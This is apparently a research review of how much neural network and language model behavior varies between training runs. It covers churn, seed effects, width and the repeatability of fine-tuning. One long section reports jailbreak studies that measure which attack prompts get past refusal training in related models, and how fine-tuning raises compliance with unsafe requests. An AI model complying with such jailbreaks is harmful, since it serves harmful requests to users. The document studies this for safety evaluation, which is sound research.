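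Seed-specific layers appeared when a network was large for the amount of data. When Nguyen and colleagues shrank the training set, narrower networks developed them too. This seems to contradict Vyas and colleagues, who found that internal representations became more alike as networks widened. But Vyas and colleagues used µP and trained for at most 20 passes through CIFAR-10, while Nguyen and colleagues used an ordinary training recipe and 300 passes.

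Networks with different representations can still give the same answers. Nguyen and colleagues removed some layers from the middle of their larger networks with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that the part of the representation specific to each seed had little effect on the output.

Their study of the outputs gives some direct evidence that increasing network size makes runs more alike. They trained up to 200 networks of each size on CIFAR-10 and recorded how many classified each test image correctly. Larger networks improved most on images that small ones got right often but not always. If the share of correct runs on an image rises from 80% to 95%, the chance that exactly one of two runs is right falls from 32% to 9.5%. On some images, though, the larger networks were right less often than the small ones.

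Much of this improvement comes from higher accuracy, which leaves less room for runs to disagree. A 14-layer network scored 92.0% on CIFAR-10 at the standard width and 96.0% at ten times that width. The maximum possible churn between two runs therefore fell from 16% to 8%, even if runs at both widths were equally likely to repeat each other's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues did not report churn at different widths after correcting for accuracy.

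### Why matching the starting weights more closely may not help

The 1/width argument concerns networks that start from unrelated weights. In *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, Ly and Gong (2026) studied pairs of networks that start from almost identical weights and train on the same examples in the same order. One might expect the trained networks to become identical as their starting points get closer.

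Their explanation uses basins, where a basin is the set of starting points from which training ends in the same place. With ordinary basins, two starting points close enough together almost always lie in the same basin. Ly and Gong argue that the basins in network training are often riddled, meaning that every starting point leading to one outcome has others arbitrarily close to it that lead elsewhere.

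They measure this by the probability f(ε) that two runs end in different places when their starting weights differ by at most ε. For small ε it follows the rule

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ.

If φ = 1, matching the weights ten times more closely makes a different outcome ten times less likely. In a tiny network with two units and four weights, Ly and Gong measured φ at about 0.08. At that value, halving the chance of a different outcome would require matching the weights nearly 6,000 times more closely.

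Ly and Gong then trained a 12-layer image network with 12,036 parameters to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, after deliberately mislabeling half of the training images. They ran these tests on CPUs with a fixed order of examples, so only the starting weights differed between runs. The churn between pairs of trained networks leveled off at about 2.9%, however closely the starting weights matched. With correct labels it was about 3.5%, until the starting weights were so close that rounding erased the difference between them.

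Ly and Gong fine-tuned a pretrained BERT model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. At close to the best learning rate, churn was 27%. Two models can disagree on a review only if one of them is wrong, so the models must have been wrong on at least 13.5% of the reviews on average. At a learning rate 500 times smaller, churn fell to 0.1%, but the models also learned less well. Models that start from nearly the same weights and hardly change during training will naturally agree. Ly and Gong found this trade-off between performance and reproducibility in most, but not all, of the settings they tested.

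These results fit Jordan's finding that changing one weight by a tenth of a percent caused nearly as much churn as changing the seed. They are also compatible with the 1/width argument, because Ly and Gong show that tiny differences can grow to full size during training, while the 1/width argument concerns how large that full size is. If wide networks from unrelated starting weights compute nearly the same function, the basin a run ends up in has little effect on its predictions.

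The two accounts would conflict if churn settled at the same level however wide the network. Ly and Gong's experiments don't show whether it does. Their detailed measurements come from one very small network, and their larger networks differ in architecture and task, so comparing their churn doesn't isolate the effect of width.

### What width might do on unfamiliar inputs

Vyas et al. and Nguyen et al. tested networks on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. Ly and Gong also used the standard datasets they trained on. These results therefore cover in-distribution behavior, where predictions are easier to reproduce.

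In principle, the 1/width argument also covers out-of-distribution inputs, because it applies to each input separately. The contributions of many units can average out on a sketch even if the network has only seen photographs. But training shapes these contributions mainly on inputs like the training data. On other inputs, they may vary more from unit to unit, so a network would need to be wider to reach the same level of agreement. The average output may also be closer to the borderline on questions that the training data never addressed, and extra width helps least near the borderline.

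The choice of recipe could also matter more on unfamiliar inputs. Under µP, the output is an average over N units, so before training its standard deviation across seeds is proportional to 1/√N. Under the standard recipe, the network divides the sum over units by √N instead of N, so the standard deviation before training is about the same at every width. Training corrects this random starting output on familiar inputs. If some of it remains on unfamiliar ones, runs that follow the standard recipe could keep disagreeing there however wide the network is.

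Even perfect agreement would leave any shared bias in place. A very wide CoinRun agent might run past the coin with every seed.

Under the 1/width rule, variance also falls slowly as models grow. With a fixed number of layers, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width. Going from 1 billion parameters, where most direct measurements stop, to the trillion in Carlsmith's calculations would make a network about 32 times as wide. The rule predicts that variance from the starting weights would fall by a factor of about 32 and, by the square-root rule, churn by a factor of about 5.6. Larger models usually also have more layers and train on more data, and in Vyas and colleagues' experiments longer training made networks of different widths less alike.

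## Do language models pretrained from different seeds grow more alike with size?

Among small language models pretrained on the same text, the larger ones make more similar predictions across seeds. The clearest measurements cover models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, tested on ordinary text like their training data. Even there, models trained from different seeds end training further apart on rare words than they started. Researchers have also repeated the pretraining of bigger models, including ten with 7 billion parameters, but those runs do not cover enough sizes and seeds to show a trend.

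### Fifty runs of one recipe

Pythia is a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023 for studying how models change during training. Each model trains for 143,000 steps on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Pile, a large collection of English documents. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained the five smallest sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) nine more times each, giving ten runs per size. The seed sets the starting weights and how documents are shuffled and packed into batches.

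Much of what they measured was stable. Larger models scored higher on multiple-choice tests, except the hardest ones, where models of every size did no better than guessing. With two exceptions, the ten runs of each size had similar accuracy. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read information such as parts of speech or sentiment from the models' internal activations, and the results followed nearly the same course during training at every size.

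Runs with similar scores agreed only moderately on individual answers, as in the image experiments. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of the seed-0 run using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, κ rose to about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training.

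The early peak does not mean that the runs had learned the same things, because accuracy was still low and van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models started out with the same wrong default answer. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports a shared error of this kind in nine runs of the 160-million-parameter model on a test with a repeated name. At one stage of training, the runs averaged 27.7% accuracy, below chance. Replacing the second occurrence with a different name reduced the error in all nine.

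Van der Wal and colleagues looked for runs whose final accuracy on any of four tasks was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They found only two, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model, which has 410 million parameters. In both runs, the training loss suddenly jumped partway through, and accuracy dropped. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that sorts each run's saved checkpoints into five states, based on properties of the weights such as their size and spread. Normal runs moved through the states in order, while the two outliers fell back to earlier ones.

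The outliers left the normal path long before their scores dropped. But predicting a poor result this way required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, so it would have saved little computing time. Two bad runs are too few to show that larger models are less stable, but they do show a kind of variance that the 1/width argument leaves out, in which most runs resemble each other and an occasional one goes wrong.

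Some seeds also tended to do better or worse than others on several tasks at once, which luck on individual questions would not explain. For each size, the researchers rescaled the scores on the four tasks so that each task had a variance of 1 across seeds, then averaged the four. If the spread came only from luck, a seed's results on different tasks would be unrelated, and the average would have a variance of about 0.25. The actual variance was between 0.58 and 0.84 at the four smaller sizes. At 410 million parameters it was 0.98, mostly because seed 4 did badly on all four tasks.

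The closest this study came to an out-of-distribution stress test was a set of tests for gender stereotypes. The results varied widely between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to small or poorly made tests rather than real differences in bias.

### Measuring the distance between two seeds

A multiple-choice score records only which of a few answers a model ranks highest. A language model actually assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared these full sets of probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If two models read the same text and assign the next token x the probabilities p(x) and q(x), then

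KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) × log( p(x) / q(x) ),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they differ.

For example, suppose two seeds have read "The cat sat on the", and only three words can follow.

| | mat | floor | chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Seed 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |

With base-2 logarithms, "mat" contributes 0.5 × log(2) = 0.5, "floor" contributes 0.25 × log(0.5) = −0.25, and "chair" contributes 0, so the KL divergence is 0.25 bits.

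KL divergence can be higher where churn is lower. The two seeds above prefer different words. If one seed gave two words probabilities of 90% and 10% and the other gave them 60% and 40%, both would prefer the same word, but the divergence would be larger, at 0.33 bits. A fall in KL divergence therefore does not guarantee an equal fall in churn.

Earlier studies correlated the models' predictions, but Fehlauer and colleagues point out that this can mislead. Two untrained models give every token almost the same probability, so their predictions are nearly identical, but the correlation between them is close to zero because their small deviations from a uniform distribution are unrelated.

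The KL divergence is an average over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 tokens of text. The pairs come from five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each model size. The text is from the Pile's validation set, which Pythia's developers had kept out of training. This is an in-distribution test because the text comes from the same source as the training data.

### Four phases of training

The distance between seeds did not simply shrink as training went on. Fehlauer and colleagues divide its course into four phases:

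1. Until about step 16, every model spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. The seeds are fairly close because none of them has learned anything.
2. From step 16 to 256, the models learn how common each token is and predict the common ones nearly regardless of context. The distance between seeds drops sharply.
3. From step 256 to 2,000, the models begin to use context, and the distance rises sharply.
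4. After about step 2,000, the seeds slowly move closer together again.

The models' predictions of real text improved steadily throughout, so in the third phase the seeds were getting closer to the true distribution of text and further from each other. They had been alike in the second phase because they all ignored context, and they diverged as they learned to use it in different ways.

The fourth phase began about when the models developed induction heads, which are parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilize training, but the only evidence for this is that the heads and the fourth phase appeared at about the same time.

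The phases also appeared when the models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The last two phases appeared in the BERT models that Sellam and colleagues released as well. Only five of those 25 models have checkpoints from during training, and none fall between the start and step 20,000, when the first two phases would have occurred.

### The effect of size

Size mattered most in the fourth phase, when runs of larger models moved back together faster. For the smallest models, the distance between runs hardly changed after step 2,000, and they ended training about as far apart as they had begun. They were close at the start only because none of them had learned anything yet. By the end, the small models had learned a good deal about English, but their predictions still differed from seed to seed.

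Every Pythia model was trained on the same amount of text, so this comparison isolates the effect of size better than most. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), which studies Pythia and two other families with repeated seeds, warns that when larger models train on more data, trends across sizes also reflect the amount of data.

The result might understate how much more alike models become with size. Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and seed 3 is one of the two outliers at 410 million parameters. Four of the ten possible pairs include seed 3, and a run that went wrong should make the largest models look less alike.

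But larger models also predict text better, and two models that both come close to the true distribution must come close to each other. Churn and accuracy have the same problem. Fehlauer and colleagues did not separate this effect from any other effect of size. Their largest model is also less than half the size at which most direct measurements stop.

### Where the seeds stay apart

Fehlauer and colleagues then grouped the test tokens by how common they were. When the next token was common, models from different seeds stopped diverging early in the third phase and stayed fairly close. They diverged sharply when it was rare, and ended training further apart than they began.

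Models trained from different seeds also agreed more on function words, such as "the", "of" and "she", than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Even at 410 million parameters, the seeds ended about as far apart on nouns as they had begun, or further. Because function words are also common, the researchers ran a regression that accounted for both word type and frequency, and higher frequency was still associated with closer agreement.

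Divergence therefore varies widely around its average over all text. In a list of example tokens, it was 0.06 for the "'t" in words like "don't", 0.41 for "known", and 2.87 for the fragment "LEY".

The seeds agreed closely on tokens that the trained models could predict almost with certainty. On all other tokens, the distance between seeds was about the same, whether the token was mildly or extremely surprising.

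### Are rare tokens a fair stand-in for unfamiliar inputs?

Rare tokens resemble unfamiliar inputs in that the training data contain little information about either. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the more often a fact appears in the pretraining text, the more likely the language model OLMo is to recall it. When a model has seen too few examples to learn the answer, chance has more influence on its guess.

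*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes filtering out passages that a model had memorized and then pretraining again on the remaining text. The new models could still complete some of the removed passages word for word. Repeated runs completed a similar number of these passages, but mostly different ones. Accuracy and churn show the same pattern of stable totals and varying individual cases.

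But rare tokens in the Pile are still in-distribution. Fehlauer and colleagues counted frequency in validation text, and a token that appears once per million tokens there would appear about 300,000 times in the training data.

The inputs in the HANS and CoinRun experiments are also unfamiliar in a different way from rare tokens. "The doctor visited the lawyer" contains only common words, and a CoinRun level with a moved coin contains only objects the agent has seen many times. But on these inputs, two rules that gave the same answer throughout training give different answers. A rare token shows how a model guesses from few examples, while a HANS pair shows which of two rules it learned from many.

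More text gives a model more examples of a rare token, but more data of the same kind would not settle which of two rules to follow when the data fit both. So the result for rare tokens supports the idea that agreement depends on how well the data cover a question, but it is weak evidence about how size affects agreement on questions the data leave open.

### When data are scarce

An experiment on averaging gives further evidence that agreement depends on data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models with several passes over only 200 million tokens of web text. They measured loss on held-out text from the same source, so this too is an in-distribution test.

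With carefully tuned training, larger models had lower loss, and the researchers estimated that an infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of three 300-million-parameter models with different seeds gave a lower loss than that. They estimated that averaging ever more such models would bring the loss down toward 3.34.

This gain directly measures how much the seeds disagree, and it would be zero if they agreed. Kim and colleagues averaged the models' log-probabilities, and for this kind of average, the improvement in loss always equals the average KL divergence from the combined prediction to the individual ones. Suppose one seed gives two words 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. The combined prediction is 50% for each. Whichever word comes next, the seeds' average loss is 1.74 bits and the combined loss is 1 bit. The difference of 0.74 bits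 is the KL divergence from the combined prediction to either seed's.

Vyas and colleagues found the opposite: one wide network beat the average of several narrow ones. The amount of training data is a likely reason for the difference. The 300-million-parameter models had more parameters than training tokens, whereas the 410-million-parameter Pythia model was trained on more than 700 tokens per parameter. Kim and colleagues estimated that averaging would still help as the individual models grew, so size alone did not remove the disagreement.

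### Ten models with 7 billion parameters

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) appear to have done the largest set of repeated pretraining runs, in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2 on 210 billion tokens. The runs used the same data order and differed only in their starting weights, so the results probably understate how much ordinary runs would differ.

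The table gives the average and standard deviation of the ten finished models' scores on each of several tests. The last column gives the largest standard deviation possible if a seed's errors on different questions were unrelated. This maximum is √(p(1 − p)/n) for an average score p on n questions, which follows from the coin-flip formula in Jordan's work.

| Test | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Most that unrelated errors allow (points) |
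|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choose the likeliest continuation) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 | 1.43 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| HumanEval (write short programs) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.75 | 2.53 |
| MMLU (academic subjects), answer by letter | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.49 | 0.37 |
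| MMLU, answer by text | 14,042 | 37.5% | 0.12 | 0.41 |

Most of the spreads are small, and the larger ones occur on tests with few questions. On HellaSwag, the standard deviation is about a quarter of what unrelated errors would produce, which suggests that most questions came out the same way for most seeds.

MMLU is the exception. In its usual form, the model must answer with the letter of one of four options. The ten models scored close to the 25% that guessing would give, yet their scores varied more than unrelated errors could explain. Perhaps each model favored certain letters, which differed by seed. When Madaan and colleagues instead compared the probabilities the models gave to the text of each answer, the spread fell to 0.12 points on the same questions. The models may therefore have learned much the same facts and differed mainly in how they handled the letter format, which they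 had not yet mastered.

These tests are not strictly in-distribution, since none consists of text from the training source, but most draw on knowledge that ordinary web text covers many times over. Unlike HANS, they were not designed to separate two rules that agree on the training data, so a small spread across seeds on these tests is no evidence that the seeds would agree on a test like HANS.

The ten 7-billion-parameter models can't show the effect of size by themselves, and they are difficult to compare with smaller models from other studies. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose accuracy varied greatly on several tests, even when the order of the data was fixed, though accuracy on HellaSwag was again fairly stable. *DataDecide* (2025), a collection of models trained on 25 mixtures of data, reports standard deviations as high as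 2 points between runs at 1 billion parameters. These smaller models also differ from the ten in data, length of training and tests, so size is only one possible reason for any difference in spread.

*DataDecide* includes three seeds at each of 14 model sizes, but its developers completed all three runs only at the largest size, 1 billion parameters. At the other sizes, they stopped the second and third runs after a quarter of the planned computation, which makes the suite less useful for measuring the effect of size. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used the completed 1-billion-parameter runs to compare refusals.

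No later set of runs appears to match the ten at 7 billion parameters. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) used three seeds for some of its 3-billion-parameter models but only one for each 7-billion-parameter model. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) uses three seeds for nearly every model at 360 million, 1.3 billion and 3.1 billion parameters, and notes that repeating runs is uncommon at this scale. Those runs were meant for comparing training methods. They also give only a rough idea of the spread, since a standard deviation estimated from three values is typically off by about half.

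## Do larger models from separate pretraining runs refuse the same harmful requests?

The PolyPythias models and the ten 7-billion-parameter models predicted ordinary text or answered test questions, so they don't show whether separate runs agree on a behavior that developers train deliberately, such as refusing harmful requests. Chang and colleagues appear to have run the closest direct test. They compared which jailbreaks (prompts worded to get a harmful request past refusal training) work on each of 150 models with 1 billion parameters. Models from separate pretraining runs on the same data differed noticeably, almost as much as models pretrained on different data. Separate runs agreed slightly more at 1 billion parameters than at 150 or 300 million, but three runs at each size are too few to establish a trend.

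### How the models are related

The 150 models start from the completed 1-billion-parameter runs in *DataDecide*, three for each of 25 mixtures of data. A newly pretrained model only continues text and does not reliably refuse anything. Chang and colleagues therefore gave all 75 pretrained models the same post-training, which is the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It had two steps:

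1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate example conversations, including some refusals of harmful requests.
2. In preference optimization, the model learned to favor the better of two answers to the same prompt.

They did this twice for each pretrained model, changing only the order of the examples. Any two of the 150 models therefore share a pretraining run, only the pretraining data, or neither.

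The test used 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public safety benchmarks. Chang and colleagues removed prompts that overlapped with the post-training data, but that data included other jailbreaks. The test prompts were therefore new examples of a partly familiar kind, a milder shift from the training data than moving the coin in CoinRun.

### Refusal profiles

Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with some randomness in word choice. Another language model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. A model's non-refusal rate for a prompt is the share of its answers that were not refusals, and its rates on all the prompts make up its refusal profile. Chang and colleagues compared models by correlating their profiles, as in this invented example with four prompts.

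| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refusal rate, prompt 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Prompt 2 | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| Prompt 3 | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Prompt 4 | 90% | 100% | 70% |
| Average | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Correlation with model A | | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Model B refuses less often than model A, but its failure rates rise and fall across prompts in exactly the same way, so the correlation is 1. Model C refuses as often as model A but fails on somewhat different prompts. The correlation measures how closely two models match in which prompts get past them, not how often prompts do so overall.

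Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate. If a model refuses a prompt half the time, the measured rate has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. Two measurements of the very same model would therefore correlate at less than 1. Chang and colleagues correct for this with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(ρ₁ × ρ₂).

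Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two models' reliabilities. A reliability is the correlation expected between two separate measurements of the same model. To estimate it, the researchers split a model's 20 answers to each prompt into two sets of ten and correlated the two profiles. If that correlation is h, the reliability with all 20 answers is 2h/(1 + h), which is higher than h because more answers reduce noise. For example, h = 0.896 gives a reliability of 0.945.

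Twelve models that Chang and colleagues built from one data mixture had reliabilities of about 0.945. Pairs that shared a pretraining run had a measured correlation of 0.930, which rises to 0.984 when divided by 0.945 to correct for sampling noise. Pairs from separate runs had a measured correlation of 0.767, which rises to about 0.81. Sampling noise therefore accounts for most of the difference between models from the same run, but only a small part of the difference between models from separate runs.

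### Separate runs on the same data

The table gives the averages for all 150 models. For prompts that one model failed to refuse at least nine times in ten, the last column shows how often the other model did the same.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Prompts that reliably work on both |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 | 60.9% |
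| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Repeating pretraining on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The effect of a new run was similar for all 25 mixtures, ranging from 0.145 to 0.209. Chang and colleagues also ranked 91 attack methods by how well they worked on each model. The same method worked best on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data.

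The profiles were distinctive enough to identify a run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs and compared its profile with those of a second set of models, also one per run. The best match came from the correct run all 75 times, and 98% of the time with only 50 randomly chosen prompts. When they tried to identify the data mixture of a run not used for the reference profile, they were right only 24 times out of 50.

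The correlation of 0.811 comes partly from differences in difficulty. Some requests are easy for any model to refuse, and some attacks work on almost any model, so even unrelated models would agree to some extent. In 1,212 of the prompts, the same requests and attack methods recur in many combinations, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each and subtract it. This increased the correlation gap from 0.210 to 0.525 between pairs of models that shared a pretraining run and pairs that did not. Models from separate runs largely agree on which requests are easy to refuse and which attacks work, but agree much less on the outcome of a particular combination.

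Models from separate runs also agreed more on harmful requests without a jailbreak than on those with one. For one data mixture, the correlation between runs was 0.890 on plain requests and 0.814 on jailbreaks. This fits the earlier finding that runs diverge more on less familiar inputs, although a correlation also depends on how widely the rates vary within each set of prompts.

All of these models share *DataDecide*'s architecture and the same post-training procedure. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in post-training with examples from other public collections, the gap was 0.178, compared with 0.175 with the original examples. They tested only one mixture of data, and the result may not hold for other model families.

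### Errors by the judge

The automated judge often mislabeled refusals as non-refusals. In a sample of 383 answers, human labelers counted 29.7% as non-refusals, while the judge counted 54.9%. The judge identified 97.7% of the non-refusals found by the human labelers, but only 52.8% of its non-refusal labels were correct.

These errors could exaggerate the main result. Two models built on the same pretraining run write very similar answers, so the judge may make the same mistake on both and make them look more alike than they are. To check, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model wrote each one. Using their labels, and without the correction for noise, models that shared a pretraining run correlated at 0.635 and models from separate runs at 0.479.

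The two labelers' labels gave a difference of 0.156, with a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294, so the judge probably did not create the effect. The judge's labels on the same answers gave 0.203, but the sample was too small to tell how much of the excess was real. The labelers also often disagreed at first and settled 332 labels by discussion.

### Repeating a run from the same seed

Chang and colleagues then pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, with identical starting weights and the same order of data. Models from the three runs correlated with one another at 0.844 (interval 0.835 to 0.853), so the seed alone did not determine which jailbreaks work. For the same mixture of data, the correlation was 0.814 between runs from different seeds and 0.985 between models that shared a pretraining run.

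The cause is probably the tiny differences in GPU arithmetic that Bhojanapalli and colleagues observed in small image networks. In a test of three short runs from this seed, the weights differed after the first training step. By the end of the first full rerun, the distance between its weights and the original model's was 94% of the distance between the weights of two models with different seeds.

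Even the small advantage of sharing a seed was inconsistent. On harmless prompts, which test whether a model refuses when it should not, runs from the same seed agreed less than runs from different seeds (0.819 vs. 0.851). Two further reruns tested the starting weights and the data order separately. Pairs that shared only the starting weights or only the data order correlated at 0.822, compared with 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. A model's weak points therefore depend on the particular run, and a developer can't reproduce them by reusing the seed.

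### Is there a trend with size?

For one data mixture, Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison at two smaller sizes, using three pretraining runs and four post-training seeds at each size.

| Parameters | Same pretraining run | Separate runs on the same data | 95% interval for separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.988 | 0.784 | 0.769 to 0.799 |
| 300 million | 0.981 | 0.770 | 0.756 to 0.784 |
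| 1 billion | 0.985 | 0.814 | 0.801 to 0.825 |

Agreement between separate runs fell slightly from 150 to 300 million parameters, then rose at 1 billion, where the interval lies just above the other two. The researchers calculated these intervals by resampling the prompts while keeping the models fixed, so the gap doesn't show whether the rise would hold for other training runs.

Each size has only three runs, and so three pairs to compare. At 1 billion parameters, the pairs correlated at 0.793, 0.815 and 0.833, a spread about as large as the differences between sizes. The jackknife, which recalculates the average correlation with each run left out in turn, gives a standard error of about 0.023. If the smaller sizes are equally uncertain, the difference between two sizes has a standard error of about 0.033. The measured differences between 1 billion and the smaller sizes are 0.030 and 0.044,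 so chance could easily explain them.

The models differ in more than size. *DataDecide* uses 100 training tokens per parameter, so the largest models trained on nearly seven times as much text as the smallest. Three of the six smaller runs continued past their planned length, and Chang and colleagues used checkpoints from shortly before the planned end. The learning rate in those three runs may have been different at that point.

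The rise is also much smaller than the 1/width rule would predict. A correlation of 0.784 means that separate runs share roughly 78.4% of the variation in their profiles, and the other 21.6% is specific to each run. If the additional parameters all go into width, a 1-billion-parameter model is about 2.6 times as wide as a 150-million-parameter one. The rule would then reduce the run-specific part from 21.6 to 8.3, giving a correlation of 78.4 / (78.4 + 8.3), or 0.90. The measured value was 0.814. This does not refute the rule, because the rule is known to weaken with long training and the larger models trained on more text, but it does suggest that added width did little to average out the differences between runs.

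Extending the comparison would take a lot of computing time. The second rerun at 1 billion parameters took about 745 processor hours, and each of the ten 7-billion-parameter runs described in the previous section took about 15,000 hours on an older type of chip.

### How often a model fails to refuse

Pretraining data had little effect on which jailbreaks worked but a larger effect on how many did. Chang and colleagues calculated each model's average non-refusal rate, adjusted it for the judge's errors, and divided the variance between models among three sources:

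| Source of variance in the average rate | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of pretraining data | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The intervals are wide, so the data may not matter more than the run. Either way, a single model doesn't reliably show the effect of its data. A model's average rate typically differed from its mixture's average by 3.4 points before adjustment, about as much as the mixtures differed from one another. Comparing two mixtures using one model from each gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged by the averages of all six models per mixture.

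The post-training seed barely affected which prompts worked but did affect the overall rate. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied this kind of chance variation in models already trained as assistants. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two collections of ordinary instructions with no safety content, using five seeds for each combination, and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests.

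Fine-tuning made every model more likely to carry out unsafe requests, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. The widest spread was among copies of the Llama model, which fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests. If each answer were independent, with about a 78% chance of compliance, each score would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, and five scores would typically span about 4.6. The actual span was about twice that, but it was the largest of many comparisons, so the usual effect of the seed is probably smaller. The two models come from different developers, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size.

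*Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two fine-tuning seeds for a larger model, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen, under three matched recipes. Rates of unsafe answers differed by at most 2.3 points between seeds, and rates of refusing harmless requests on one standard test differed by up to 8.0 points. With two seeds, this is only a rough indication. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares released models and finds that refusal rates vary less within a model family than between families, even across sizes and generations. It suggests that post-training goals influence refusal rates more than size does, but it does not measure variation between repeated runs.

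All three studies measure overall rates, so they do not show whether repeated runs would refuse the same requests.

### Branches of a single run

Models with similar test scores can differ because of chance or because of the data used late in training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, copied a partly pretrained 1-billion-parameter model six times and trained each copy on a different collection of 500 million tokens, equal to about 1% of the text the model had already seen. One copy received ordinary web text, another received discussions of harmful requests and safe responses, and the rest received other kinds of text. All six then had the same post-training.

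After supervised fine-tuning, the six copies scored within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. Preference optimization, which was meant to make them more helpful, then made them less likely to refuse harmful requests. The refusal score fell by 32.2 points for the copy that had seen web text and by 24.0 for the copy that had seen safety text. This 8.2-point difference had a standard deviation of only 0.9 across three seeds, so it was not due to chance. The copy that had seen safety text also refused more harmless requests, so the safety text did not make it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

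Lu and colleagues gave two copies of a model the same safety text and web text in opposite orders, and the order affected how much their refusal rates fell. Averaged over three tests, the refusal rate fell by about 21 points for the copy that saw the safety text last and about 36 points for the copy that saw it first. A similar difference appeared after a different kind of training, on arithmetic. The refusal rate fell by 6.1 points for copies that saw safety text last and 16.9 points for copies that saw web text last, though both learned the task equally well.

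An ordinary test would miss this path dependence, since the copies looked alike until further training separated them. It differs from run-to-run variance because a known difference in the data caused it and it recurred across seeds. It also shrank as the last portion of data made up less of the total. The advantage of the safety text was 9.1 points when the final 500 million tokens followed 49 billion others, 3.0 points after 504 billion, and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. The model had the same number of parameters each time, so the decline comes from longer pretraining, not from a larger model.

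## Does a larger pretrained model make repeated fine-tuning runs more alike?

Repeated fine-tuning runs do not reliably become more alike when they start from a larger pretrained model. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each, and the larger one's accuracy varied more, probably because some of its runs failed to learn the task. In models with up to 671 billion parameters, fine-tuning on a narrow task can cause broad bad behavior. The average effect is larger in larger models, but it still varies from seed to seed. That comparison used only two seeds per model, and researchers do not appear to have compared many sizes with many seeds each.

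### What a shared starting point fixes

Every fine-tuning run of this kind starts from the same pretrained weights, which removes a large source of variation. This is probably why post-training with a different seed barely changed which jailbreaks worked on Chang and colleagues' models. Fine-tuning is also short and usually moves the weights only a little. For small movements, a network's output is roughly

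f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + g(x) · (w − w₀),

where w₀ stands for the pretrained weights and g(x) for how fast the output changes as each weight moves away from w₀. A model of this form is linear in its weights. With a standard loss and a penalty on large changes, it has exactly one best solution, and every run approaches that solution whatever the order of the examples. Jordan trained a penalized linear model on CIFAR-10 repeatedly, and its accuracy had a standard deviation below 0.01 points, against 0.15 for his neural networks. Fine-tuning should be similarly repeatable if the weights stay near their starting point, as in Ly and Gong's BERT runs at a very low learning rate.

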